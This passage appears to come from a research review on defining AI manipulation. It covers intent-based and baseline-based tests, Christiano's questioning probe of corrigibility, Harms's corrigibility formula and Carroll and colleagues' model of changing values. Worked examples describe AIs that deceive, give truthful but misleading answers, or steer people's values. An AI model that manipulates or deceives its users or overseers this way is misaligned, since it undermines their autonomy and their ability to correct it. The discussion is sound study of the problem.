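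An intent-based definition therefore needs another clause, which the value model can supply. Under the resulting definition, an AI manipulates a person if it intends an influence that the person would not endorse. Endorsing an influence here means approving of it beforehand. The pupil would approve of being taught fractions, but the billionaire would not approve of the stacked pile.

The workable reading of the clause is that the AI intends the influence and predicts, using its value model, that the person would reject it. If the AI had to intend the person's disapproval, almost nobody would count as a manipulator. The valet, for example, would be happy if his employer approved of the stacked pile, so the disapproval isn't part of his reason for acting.

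On this reading, mistakes in the model can excuse the AI. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an old example in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who was in the road. An AI with a faulty value model could likewise intend an influence without recognising it as one the person would reject. The influence would then not count as manipulation under the definition, and a check based on the definition would fail to flag it. An AI that never consulted its model would have less of an excuse, and might still be reckless on Baron's account.

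The model could also evaluate the AI's reasons. A commenter on *The limits of corrigibility* considered the billionaire who wants to learn what makes a good charity. The commenter finds it acceptable for the AI to steer him towards administrative costs because it has noticed that he is frugal, but not because charities are then easier for the AI to assess. Ideally, the AI would tell him which approaches would persuade him and ask which he would endorse. The message might be identical whichever reason the AI had, so a model given only the message couldn't distinguish the two.

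### Asking the AI what it is trying to do

If the influencer's reasons matter, someone has to find out what they are. In the same comments, Christiano said he would not want an AI to try to make him value something without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. He proposed asking it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it replied that it was trying to get him to believe X, he would tell it that it had misunderstood what he wanted, and a corrigible AI would change its behaviour.

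Because the AI might lie, Christiano would ask it related questions and look for inconsistent answers. A lying AI would need increasingly elaborate lies to avoid being caught. He thought enough probing could show whether the AI is behaving corrigibly or working hard to undermine our understanding. He hoped this would give a definition with no ambiguous cases between the two, which would be useful even if people rarely carried out the test.

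Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than others he had seen, but replied that it is trivial to mislead someone with truthful answers. If asked what he was trying to achieve, the valet could say that he wanted to help his employer write his will as well as possible, as his job requires, and this might be true.

Armstrong's reply is strongest when the billionaire asks only one general question. A specific question, such as "Why did you put these three pictures on top?", is much harder to answer in a way that is true but misleading. But the billionaire would think to ask this only if he already suspected the order of the pictures, and a more intelligent adviser has more choices that nobody will think to question. Armstrong was fairly hopeful that researchers could train an AI to give informative answers, which would make the test more useful.

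Researchers can also test an AI's intent without relying on its own account. Ward and colleagues settle an outcome in advance and see whether the system's behaviour changes. They told GPT-4, a 2023 language model, to get a user to say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. To test an AI valet, one could tell it that the will is already signed and can't be changed. If it then stops favouring unflattering pictures of Henry, it was probably using them to influence the will.

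The method can mislead the tester. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once they knew how. More likely, naming the explosive either showed the model what the text was about or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Ward and colleagues accept both readings as possible. Telling an AI valet that the will is final could have a similar side effect, by showing it that someone cares about the order of the photographs.

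### The sincere adviser with a biased view

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, raised the case of an AI that passes the questioning test honestly. This adviser openly sets out the arguments on a moral question but gives some kinds of argument too much weight. Questioning it would reveal no inconsistency because it isn't hiding anything, but it could persuade the user of something false while trying to help.

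Christiano replied that his goal was an AI that tries to help people in the way they want to be helped, and that this can't rule out moral error. People who deliberate without an AI also get things wrong. Dai answered that he wanted an AI at least as competent in philosophy and in learning values as it is in science and persuasion, not a perfect one. Otherwise, small errors about how users want their values to develop could compound, and each change would alter the person whose wishes the AI consults next. Where users have only a vague idea of how they want to develop, the AI's own tendencies would largely decide how they do. Christiano agreed that these were real problems but gave them lower priority than corrigibility.

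It seems right that the sincere adviser doesn't manipulate anyone, just as a teacher with a mistaken theory doesn't. But this limits how well an intent-based definition can protect the user, because an honest bias may harm them as much as a trick would.

### An adviser with no stake in the answer

Another proposal is to remove the aim rather than examine it. The AI would supply relevant information without trying to steer what the person ends up wanting. Under Ward and colleagues' test, fixing the person's final wishes would not change the AI's behaviour. The valet would bring the albums but have no preference about the will.

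The obstacle is Steven Byrnes's point that an explainer has to care whether the listener understands. A good explainer notices confusion, tries another example and stops once the listener understands, so what the explainer does depends on the listener's understanding. An AI that didn't care whether the listener understood would have no reason to do any of this.

A small experiment by Sahbane and colleagues shows the problem in an extreme form. An adviser sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal to a guesser, who can't see the number. The adviser normally scores when the guess is right, but one time in ten it can score more if the guess is off by one. With ordinary training, the adviser learned to mislead the guesser on those occasions. The researchers then trained a second adviser as though its signal had no effect on the guess. It didn't deceive the guesser, but it also learned nothing,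 because it could score only by influencing the guess. A third adviser could influence the guess, but could adopt a new strategy only if that strategy passed a check against the definition of deception. It learned to report the number honestly every time.

The games are tiny, and the check examines every possible situation and requires a safe strategy to start from, so the result isn't evidence that the method would work on a chatbot. But it illustrates why one might prefer to screen an AI's influence rather than remove its interest in having influence.

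A compromise would be to let the AI care about some effects and not others. The valet could care whether his employer remembers the nephews accurately but be indifferent to what each inherits. This works reasonably well for the will, but less well for the billionaire who wants to learn about charities, since teaching him what to look for will shape what he wants. Indifference also removes only the AI's motive to change what a person wants, so the AI could still do so by accident. Armstrong included indifference among techniques that, at best, turn an AI's manipulation of a person into a random walk instead of a directed process, and a random walk can still take someone far from where they began.

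### Objective or effect in the EU's AI Act

European legislators faced the same choice between aims and effects, and their draft covered both. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discuss the version of Article 5(1)(a) that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, before the Act was final. That version prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must also appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and meet the requirement of significant harm.

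Intent still matters under this wording, because "purposefully" applies to the technique. But a company wouldn't escape the ban just by showing that the distortion was not its objective. If a system purposefully used a manipulative technique to keep people watching, and this distorted a financial decision in a harmful way, the draft could apply. Franklin and colleagues interpret "purposefully" using Ashton's four conditions, which would bring back the difficulty of showing what a system foresees.

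They also object that the draft protects behaviour but not preferences. An AI could change what someone wants now and affect their behaviour only much later, when the link would be hard to prove. They recommend that the ban also cover distorting preferences.

Even a test of effects needs a baseline. The draft refers to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, but it doesn't specify what "otherwise" means for the billionaire. If he had seen no albums, he might have divided his money equally. After seeing a fair selection of photographs, he might have left Henry slightly less, and after seeing the biased one, almost nothing.

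## Can manipulation be judged by how far a person is moved from a baseline?

Under an outcome-based definition, influence is manipulative because of the state it leaves the person in, compared with some baseline. Comparing the billionaire's will with the one he would otherwise have written is a test of this kind. It doesn't require knowing what the influencer was trying to do, which is a considerable advantage when the influencer is a neural network whose reasoning nobody understands.

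### The general formula

Most proposals of this kind fit one pattern. The check calculates

M(π) = D(V_π, V_b)

and flags the influence if M(π) is greater than τ.

- π is the AI's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation.
- V_π is the person's state at some chosen time if the AI follows π. Usually this means their values, but it can include beliefs or moods.
- V_b is the baseline, the state that V_π is compared with.
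- D is a measure of distance, which is zero when the two states are identical.
- τ is the amount of influence the designers are willing to tolerate.

Unless V_b is the person's state at the start, nobody can observe it, because the person lives through only one version of events. Someone has to estimate it instead.

In an invented example, a woman uses an AI budgeting assistant. Her weight on saving over spending is a number between 0 and 1, and D is the difference between two such weights. Her weight starts at 0.70. Without the assistant it would fall to 0.60 over the next year, because her friends have started taking expensive holidays. With the assistant it falls to 0.40. If she thought about how much to save for a very long time in good conditions, she would settle at 0.35.

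| Baseline | Weight on saving | Distance from 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her values at the start | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Her values if the assistant had done nothing | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Her values after long reflection | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The assistant sent her the same messages in all three cases, but the judgement depends on the baseline. If τ is 0.25, the check flags the assistant when the baseline is her starting values and passes it when the baseline is inaction. When the baseline is the endpoint of long reflection, the assistant seems to have helped her, since she is now 0.05 from that endpoint and would otherwise have been 0.25 from it.

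### The person's starting values

The person's starting values are the simplest baseline, because one can measure them before the AI does anything. Carroll and colleagues cite work on recommender systems that treats any significant change in preference as manipulation. They object that people also change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good. For example, a news recommender that keeps its readers informed will change their beliefs. In the savings example, 0.10 of the 0.30 change would have happened without the assistant.

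This baseline can also miss real influence. Suppose the assistant kept the woman at 0.70 by hiding her friends' holiday photographs. Her distance from the start would be zero, even though she would have moved by 0.10 if the assistant hadn't hidden them. An AI that minimised this distance would have a reason to stop people from changing their minds.

### What the person would value if the AI did nothing

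Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used inaction as the baseline in 2024, when he tried to write down a formula for corrigibility. He wanted to reward an AI for empowering people, which roughly means increasing their ability to shape the world according to their values through their own actions. But an AI that cared only about empowerment would have no objection to brainwashing. If it could make someone more powerful by replacing their values, it would do so. Harms therefore multiplied empowerment by a second term:

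corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

π₀ is the "null policy" of doing nothing, and P(V | π) is the probability distribution over the person's values if the AI follows π. The function sim measures how similar two distributions are, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they don't overlap. One version Harms suggests is e^(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

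Suppose that if the AI does nothing, there is a 90% chance that the billionaire will go on caring more about kindness than flattery. After a certain conversation, the chance would be 50%. Then

KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51,

and sim is 0.6. The AI loses 40% of the score it would have earned for the same empowerment with no effect on his values.

It would lose just as much if the conversation were a lesson on the history of philosophy that happened to have the same effect. Harms gives teaching the history of philosophy as an example of something harmless that his measure discourages. He offered the measure as a stopgap because he knew of no better way to penalise bad changes in values while leaving room for growth. (He later abandoned the whole formula after discovering that its measure of power could reward an AI for ruining the world. That is a separate fault from the problems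 with the baseline.)

A commenter pointed out that the AI also couldn't protect anyone. If a swindler's advertisements would have changed the billionaire's values, then blocking them moves him further from the inaction baseline. Harms agreed and thought the problem was even worse. The AI couldn't give the billionaire tools to protect himself, and in the extreme case it might manipulate him on the swindler's behalf, to bring his values to where they would have been if the AI had done nothing.

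The comparison also gives strange results over long periods. An owner whose AI did nothing would probably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have changed the owner's values, the actual AI has a reason to make the same changes itself.

As a remedy, Harms suggests comparing the AI's behaviour with a very short period of inaction. The AI is assumed to have a minuscule chance of freezing for a minute, and the baseline is what the person would value if that happened. Blocking the swindler is then acceptable, because a one-minute freeze would barely affect the billionaire's values. But a short comparison makes slow influence harder to detect. If the budgeting assistant reduces the woman's weight on saving by 0.01 a day, compared with freezing for that day, a daily check with a tolerance of 0.05 will never flag it, even though the total reduction will reach 0.20 after 20 days.

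Setting the tolerance to zero wouldn't solve this. Harms notes that almost any action may have a tiny chance of changing someone's values, so a rule with a large fixed penalty for any change would penalise nearly every action.

### Telling someone that the shop is closed

Steven Byrnes thought Harms had understated how bad the stopgap was, since it would also penalise the AI for telling someone plain facts that change what they want. Harms replied that his penalty applies to changes in terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not to changes in their plans for getting them. The AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, even though they will then give up their plan to go there. But Harms does want to penalise an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts. Byrnes added a note to his essay saying he might have overstated his criticism.

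The reply deals with the shop case, but other cases require a judgement about which wants are terminal. The woman might value saving for its own sake, or only because she is afraid of being poor in old age. In the second case, if the assistant shows her that her pension is larger than she thought, her weight on saving could fall to 0.40 without any change in her terminal values, and the penalty would be zero. If the assistant had instead made her care less about her old age, the penalty would apply, even if her weight on saving ended up the same.

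Looking only at terminal values also misses the valet. The billionaire still cares about exactly the same things after looking through the stacked pile, but he remembers Henry unfairly. Harms has a separate score for manipulation that might catch this:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1.

This is above zero if the AI changes the person's values, disempowers them, or both. The stacked pile plausibly disempowers the billionaire, because his will no longer reflects what he cares about. But detecting this depends entirely on the measure of power, the part of the formula that turned out to be faulty. One could instead compare beliefs as well as values, but then telling someone that the shop is closed would again count as influence.

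### Drift without the system

A recommender system has to show its users something, so doing nothing isn't really an option as a baseline. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and other co-authors had proposed a substitute. They define "natural preference shifts" as the changes users would undergo if the system chose its recommendations at random, which approximates having no recommender. This baseline allows for people changing anyway. They propose flagging a policy for further investigation if it shifts preferences in a significantly different way. The paper acknowledges that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless policies.

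Random recommendations are one way to represent the absence of a recommender. Carroll and colleagues also mention showing posts in reverse chronological order, using a competitor's recommender, and not using any platform. The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured shift. Suppose that without her budgeting assistant, the woman would have used a rival product that brought her weight on saving down to 0.42. Against that baseline, her own assistant has moved her by only 0.02. If every company in a market sold manipulative assistants, each assistant could pass the test when compared with a competitor's.

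The natural drift may also be bad, which would make it a poor standard for judging the AI. Carroll and colleagues ask what should happen if users would become more polarised, or move to the political left or right, without the system. Similarly, a person might drift into gambling if left alone. An assistant that talked him out of it would move him far from the baseline, while one that did nothing as he lost his savings would score zero.

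According to Carroll and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues restrict the comparison to what they call the "delicate state", the aspects of a person, such as beliefs or moods, that the designers don't want the AI to have an incentive to change. The designers can then specify the natural distribution of those aspects. For the program that orders a student's maths exercises, they could include the student's mood in the delicate state but not the student's knowledge of fractions.

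Carroll and colleagues doubt that it will be easy to decide what belongs in the delicate state. The right answer may also differ between users of the same product. Someone who asks a budgeting assistant to help them stop hoarding money wants it to change their attitude to saving, while someone who only asks for a monthly total probably doesn't. The designers can't decide what belongs in the delicate state for both users without knowing something about what each wants.

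### Counterfactual harm

All of these measures treat a beneficial change and a harmful change of the same size alike. The counterfactual definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues cite, which comes from Richens and colleagues, instead compares how well off a person is with how well off she would have been. In symbols, the harm from an action *a* is

H(*a*) = U(what happens without *a*) − U(what happens with *a*),

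where U measures how well off she is. A positive result means that the action harmed her. Talking the gambler out of gambling is no longer a problem, because it leaves him better off.

But an AI that changes what someone values may also change what counts as being better off. Suppose the woman saves a share of her spare income equal to her weight on saving, so she saves 60% without the assistant and 40% with it. Suppose also that she is worse off the further this share is from the share that is best by her values.

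| Values used to judge | Gap without the assistant | Gap with the assistant | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start (0.70) | 0.10 | 0.30 | Harmed |
| After a year without the assistant (0.60) | 0 | 0.20 | Harmed |
| After a year with the assistant (0.40) | 0.20 | 0 | Better off |
| After long reflection (0.35) | 0.25 | 0.05 | Better off |

The baseline for her behaviour is the same in every row, but the verdict depends on whose values define U. The values the AI has produced are a poor guide because, as *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* points out, a brainwashed person would by definition be happy, in hindsight, to have been brainwashed. Even with those values excluded, the three remaining candidates do not all give the same verdict.

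### Many baselines instead of one

A commenter on the same essay outlined a proposal that doesn't rely on a single baseline. The AI imagines the person's long-term future self after each action it could take, and performs an action only if these future selves approve of it in aggregate. Suppose the AI could show someone an irresistible advertisement that would make them want a world full of paperclips. The future self who saw it would be delighted with the result, but most of the others never saw it and would hate the result, so the AI doesn't show the advertisement.

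The proposal works less well if the possible influences are lopsided. The commenter imagines one powerful experience that would increase how much a person cares about cats relative to dogs by 1, and no experience that would push them towards dogs. If futures that include the experience get half the weight, the person might move by 0.5. If the experience is so elaborate that it gets very little weight, they would hardly move. The designers no longer have to choose one baseline, but they have to choose how much weight each possible future gets, which can determine the result.

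Another commenter suggested to Harms that an instruction could come with an approved amount of influence. Most ways of teaching someone philosophy, for example, will change the student's mind about something. The AI would choose a typical way, avoiding both lessons that change the student unusually much and lessons contrived to leave all their opinions intact. Harms found this promising but imagined a propagandist who rewards AIs for brainwashing their users. An AI could earn that reward by using the influence allowed for a philosophy lesson to change the student by an ordinary amount, but in a direction they never asked for.

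### Judging what the distance measures

How a person is moved matters as well as the direction. The budgeting assistant could bring the woman from 0.70 to 0.40 by showing her accurate figures for her pension, or by sending her holiday photographs whenever she felt lonely. Either way, she would end up the same distance from every baseline in the first table, including the one based on long reflection. Harms himself holds that one can manipulate a person into something better for them than they would have chosen.

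A value model can distinguish between the two routes if it correctly predicts that, asked beforehand, she would approve of seeing the pension figures and object to the photographs. It could also help decide which of her attitudes the assistant may change. The distance would still be useful for finding conversations that need a closer look, as *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes. But a small distance shouldn't exempt a message from the check, because the woman might object to a change of 0.02 that came through her loneliness and welcome a change of 0.30 that came from the pension figures.

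## Whose approval counts: the person before, after, or on reflection?

The woman with the budgeting assistant would have objected to the holiday photographs beforehand, but by the end of the year she may be glad of them, because she cares less about saving and is enjoying her money. A value model has to predict the approval of a particular version of her, and its designers have to choose which one.

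Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Suppose the assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging healthy habits does. Alice ends up eating badly without feeling guilty and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the original instructions.

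### Approval beforehand

The main reason to ask Alice in advance is that the influence can't have affected her answer yet. But people often don't see the point of a change until they have been through it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns at the start what its user wants and tries to satisfy those wants over many conversations. If the user begins by approving of some unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

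They also imagine a robot that helps someone play a cooking game. The player likes delivering plates and doesn't care about onions, but doing a task makes them enjoy it more, so putting a single onion in a pot would leave them liking both tasks equally. The player would then spend more time on onions, which has no value by their original tastes. A robot that scores the game by those original tastes therefore has a reason to stop the player from picking up an onion, even when cooking it would help them win.

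In both examples, the person's earlier self judges outcomes. One can instead ask people beforehand which *kinds of influence* they approve of, and this hinders growth less. A student who enrols on a philosophy course doesn't know what she will believe at the end, but she has agreed to let the arguments change her mind. Similarly, the chatbot's user might want it to challenge his habits of thought, even though he still approves of all those habits.

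This kind of approval depends on what people imagine the process can do, which is a weakness. Someone who agrees to an hour of friendly debate is probably thinking of a human opponent. Their agreement means much less if the opponent can talk almost anyone into almost anything.

### Approval afterwards

People who judge a change afterwards know what it is like to live with it. Many adults are grateful for lessons they resented as children. But people who have been successfully brainwashed also approve afterwards, and if Alice has stopped worrying about her health, she will say that her assistant did well.

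Chatbot developers already rely on something close to approval after the fact. In a common training method, people compare finished responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues point out that, without special precautions, this method may teach a model to win these comparisons by any available means, such as flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information.

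A well-known standard for nudges is ambiguous in a similar way. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, while leaving all the options open. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the idea, hold that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden objected that the phrase does not specify which of a person's judgements counts. Suppose a cafeteria puts fruit at the front and cake at the back. A customer who takes the fruit may be content with it, but she might have been just as content with the cake. Supporters of nudging can answer that the standard is what she would choose with full information and complete self-control. Sugden doubts that people have a coherent set of such preferences underneath their mistakes. He also sees little evidence that most people who choose cake regard it as a failure of self-control.

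Sunstein accepted part of the criticism. He thinks the standard works when people already have a clear preference, as when a satnav helps a driver get where she wants to go, and when people know they have trouble with self-control and want help. But he concedes that it gives no single answer when people would be content with the result of either nudge, or when the nudge creates the preference that leads people to approve of it. An AI that talks to someone every day will probably run into this last problem often.

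### Approval on reflection

One could ask what Alice would approve of under ideal conditions, rather than rely on her approval before or after she is influenced. Some philosophers judge actions by the reactions of an "ideal observer", who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that an AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were.

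Carroll and colleagues object that nobody is ever in this condition, so nobody can observe what an idealised person approves of. Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory even requires the observer to be omniscient. An AI would have to infer the idealised answer from an actual person's behaviour, which means knowing which parts of that behaviour are mistakes. There may also be more than one idealised answer. If the billionaire would choose a medical charity after hearing the arguments in one order and an animal charity after hearing them in another, further reflection might not settle which choice represents him.

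The philosopher John Christman has a more modest test, which he designed to decide whether a desire is really a person's own. Roughly, a desire fails if the person would have resisted its formation had they paid attention to how it was forming. The person must also be able to reflect properly, so their acceptance doesn't count if the influence has damaged that ability. The woman with the budgeting assistant probably wouldn't have resisted the effect of her pension figures, but she probably would have resisted the effect of the photographs if she had noticed that they arrived whenever she felt lonely.

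Christman's question suits a value model quite well, since it is about the influence and doesn't require predicting what an omniscient person would think. The question is less useful when an influence leaves someone able to reflect but changes the standards they reflect with. Suppose an AI gradually converts a man to a conspiracy theory. He may think carefully about how this happened and conclude that he was lucky to find someone who told him the truth. Whether he says he would have resisted depends on how far into the conversion he is asked.

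### The original user and the current user

An AI that keeps checking with its user has this problem continually, because any earlier influence will affect the user's next answer. In the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*, Wei Dai asked whether a corrigible AI should answer to the original user, with the beliefs and values they had at the start, or to the current one.

The question bears on Christiano's claim that corrigibility has a "basin of attraction". He expects an AI that starts out roughly corrigible to become more so, because users will notice when it has misunderstood them and correct it. Dai argued that this fails if the AI is supposed to serve the original user, because once the AI has convinced someone of a false claim, nothing pushes it back towards the original belief. If the AI serves the current user, Dai argued, the user keeps correcting it, but according to values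 that the AI may have helped to change, so the AI can move the basin itself.

Christiano chose the current user, because he agreed that there is no basin of attraction otherwise. He also accepted that users, AIs and anything else in the world can change the target. He wanted the AI to change people's values in the way they want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected in the normal way.

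Christiano doubted that AI is unusual in this respect. New kinds of work, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religious belief have changed people's values over the past few centuries. He found it plausible that these developments have caused more unendorsed change in values than AI will. Dai disagreed. He expected that once superintelligent AIs exist, most interactions between people will pass through them, and that this will affect people far more than any other change in communications technology.

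Serving the current user has an obvious drawback in Alice's case, since the assistant would order the fast food. It works better for the billionaire who is going senile and wants help deciding as he would have in his prime. His current self is asking the AI to defer to his earlier self, so the AI can do that without overruling anyone, though it still has to find out what he was like then.

### Judging a future before it happens

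Christiano later worked out a more detailed way for people to stay in charge while their values develop. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about getting an AI to report what it knows about the results of its plans, including facts that don't show up on camera. In the paper's basic set-up, the AI predicts what would follow from each of many possible actions, and people evaluate the predicted futures before it acts.

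If the AI acted first and people scored the results, it could get a high score by changing the people who do the scoring. People who evaluate a plan beforehand haven't yet been affected by it, so they can reject a future full of contented paperclip makers even though everyone living in it would approve.

People today can't judge every detail of a distant future, so an appendix to Christiano and colleagues' report describes a chain of delegation. A user looks at the AI's predictions for tomorrow and chooses the person whose judgement they would most trust, usually some version of themselves. The AI predicts whom that person would choose for the following day, and so on. It then picks its present action according to how much the last person in the chain would like it. Each choice covers only a short period and can rest on simple facts, such as whether a possible version of the user had dinner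 or missed it. Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors at each stage could lead to a bad outcome. They reply that people already live this way, since their actions today affect who they will be tomorrow.

Even a person who judges the outcome in advance can miss subtle manipulation. Looking at tomorrow's version of herself, she can see that she is fed and unharmed, but she may not see that a clever talker has changed what she will later conclude. The report's methods for getting information out of the AI wouldn't reveal this either, because they don't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people can't understand.

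The proposal therefore relies on manipulation being rare unless someone chooses their actions very carefully to bring it about, so the AI doesn't have to identify it. The method is to compare many possible future selves. In the earlier example, the selves who never saw the paperclip advert outnumber the one who did. Beforehand, the viewer had no strong preference about which advert to watch, so they would have been equally willing to delegate to any of these selves. The AI can therefore give very little weight to the one who saw the paperclip advert, without anyone having to understand how the advert works.

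Christiano and colleagues also separate the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it. The evaluator comes from a different possible future and relies on the AI's predictions about the one being evaluated. Making a future's inhabitants easier to please therefore doesn't improve that future's score.

Comparing many possible selves can go wrong even when nobody is manipulating anyone. In one thought experiment, small changes to the air would slowly drive people mad. If the AI considers many mixtures of gases, most of the future selves will be mad, and the sane ones will look like the exception. The proposed remedy gives extra weight to conditions similar to those that humans are adapted to. It doesn't simply trust the default outcome, because that default may include someone else manipulating the user. The whole approach is presented as a current best guess. One unsolved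 difficulty is that the AI would have to determine what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently.

Evaluating in foresight also loses its advantage if the evaluators can't understand the future they are shown. Its technology, customs and ideologies may be so unfamiliar that they resort to checking whether the people in it say they are happy. The same problem arises if the AI's prediction consists mostly of reports written by those people. In both cases, the evaluators are relying on the judgment of people the AI may have influenced. Footage of people eating, working and talking to their friends would be harder to distort in this way, but it would only show that nothing is obviously wrong.

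A chatbot's next message is usually much easier to evaluate in advance than the far future, because the message's effects are smaller and closer. The billionaire can say whether he wants his valet to stack the photographs without having to imagine a new civilisation.

### Would the person mind finding out?

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its AI models to behave, has a simpler test. Claude should suspect manipulation if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or if it expects the person to be upset to learn about the influence.

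The valet fails on both counts. He wouldn't want to explain why Henry's worst pictures are on top, and his employer would be angry to find out. A value model can also predict that anger more easily than it can predict what the employer would think after ideal reflection, because people sometimes find out that someone has influenced them, and the AI can learn from how they react.

But the result of the test depends on when the person finds out about the influence. If an AI has already converted a man to a conspiracy theory, he may learn exactly how it did so and be grateful. To avoid this, the AI would have to predict how he would react if it told him before the influence took effect. The test is then a form of approval beforehand, with the useful addition that the person knows what the influencer is doing.

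An AI's comfort with disclosing its methods is less informative when it doesn't understand its own influence. An adviser who sincerely gives some moral arguments too much weight would happily disclose everything he knows about his methods. Someone who is upset to learn how they were influenced was also not necessarily manipulated. A smoker might be annoyed to discover that his doctor chose the most frightening accurate statistics, and still think the doctor was right to show them to him.

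### A formal model of changing values

Most AI training assumes that a single, fixed reward function scores what the system does. In the standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process, there is a set of states of the world and a set of actions. There are also probabilities for how each action changes the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this model to people whose values change. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, and write it as

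M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of reward parameters. Each parameter θ represents a condition that the person could be in, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge the AI's actions.
- A is the set of actions available to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person moves to condition θ′, if the AI takes action *a* when the world is in state *s* and the person is in condition θ.
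- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. It gives the score that a person in condition θ would assign to that step.

Any version of the person can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different condition. In ordinary life, too, a sober person can have firm views about what friends should do when that person is drunk.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores each step at −100 if the AI shows him conspiracy theories and 10 if it does nothing. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at 100 and −100 instead. If Bob starts as his ordinary self and the AI acts three times, the totals are as follows.

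| Who scores the steps | AI does nothing each time | AI shows conspiracy theories each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

The two Bobs disagree about which policy is best, so the paper calls this DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous". The total in the third row is 100 because the ordinary Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and the conspiracy theorist scores the next two at 100 each. If the AI acted only twice, showing him conspiracy theories would score −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing would score 20, so converting Bob scores higher only if the AI acts at least three times.

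If the ordinary Bob really doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, he could lower his score for the first exposure to −1,000. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the ordinary Bob could lower his again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, and the model doesn't determine where the escalation should stop. Adding the two selves' scores together also assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which philosophers and economists dispute.

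### Eight ways to score the AI

The paper compares eight objectives that an AI could maximise when a person's values can change. Three more examples help to distinguish them. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet. His AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and score each step of it at −10. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI trainer could nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but after exercising she does, even for times when she will be tired again. The third example is clickbait, which readers like at first but which later makes them disillusioned with the service.

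| Objective | Whose reward function scores the outcome | What influence it permits | Where it is too cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converting Bob, if there are at least three steps | Won't nudge Diana if there are only two steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Almost anything the person ends up approving of; converts Bob even if there is only one step | Rarely, since earlier objections don't count |
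| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Pushing Derek into poetry and keeping him there | Resists later changes of mind, including good ones |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI, weighted by probability | Pushing Derek into poetry; serving clickbait | Gives no credit for improving someone's values beyond their natural drift |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI must leave the course of their values unchanged | No influence on values | Often permits only inaction; rules out much teaching and therapy |
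| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, ignoring all later ones | Serving clickbait; pushing Derek into poetry | Won't nudge tired Diana; can't plan for later benefits |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers have chosen as correct | Anything that scores well by the chosen values, even if it moves the person away from them | Depends on the choice; never nudges if they choose tired Diana |
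| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Only influence that none of them rates below inaction | One objection can block everything, as with Diana |

The initial, final and privileged rewards correspond roughly to a person's approval before being influenced, afterwards and on reflection. The match is only rough because these objectives score whole sequences of events, whereas a person can approve of being influenced without having a view on the outcome.

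Final reward gives a strange result for Derek. The best policy is to push him into poetry at every step except the last, and then do nothing. The final score then presumably comes from Derek after he has regained his old ambition, when he is delighted to have spent so long as a poet. His unhappiness during nearly all of that time doesn't affect the total.

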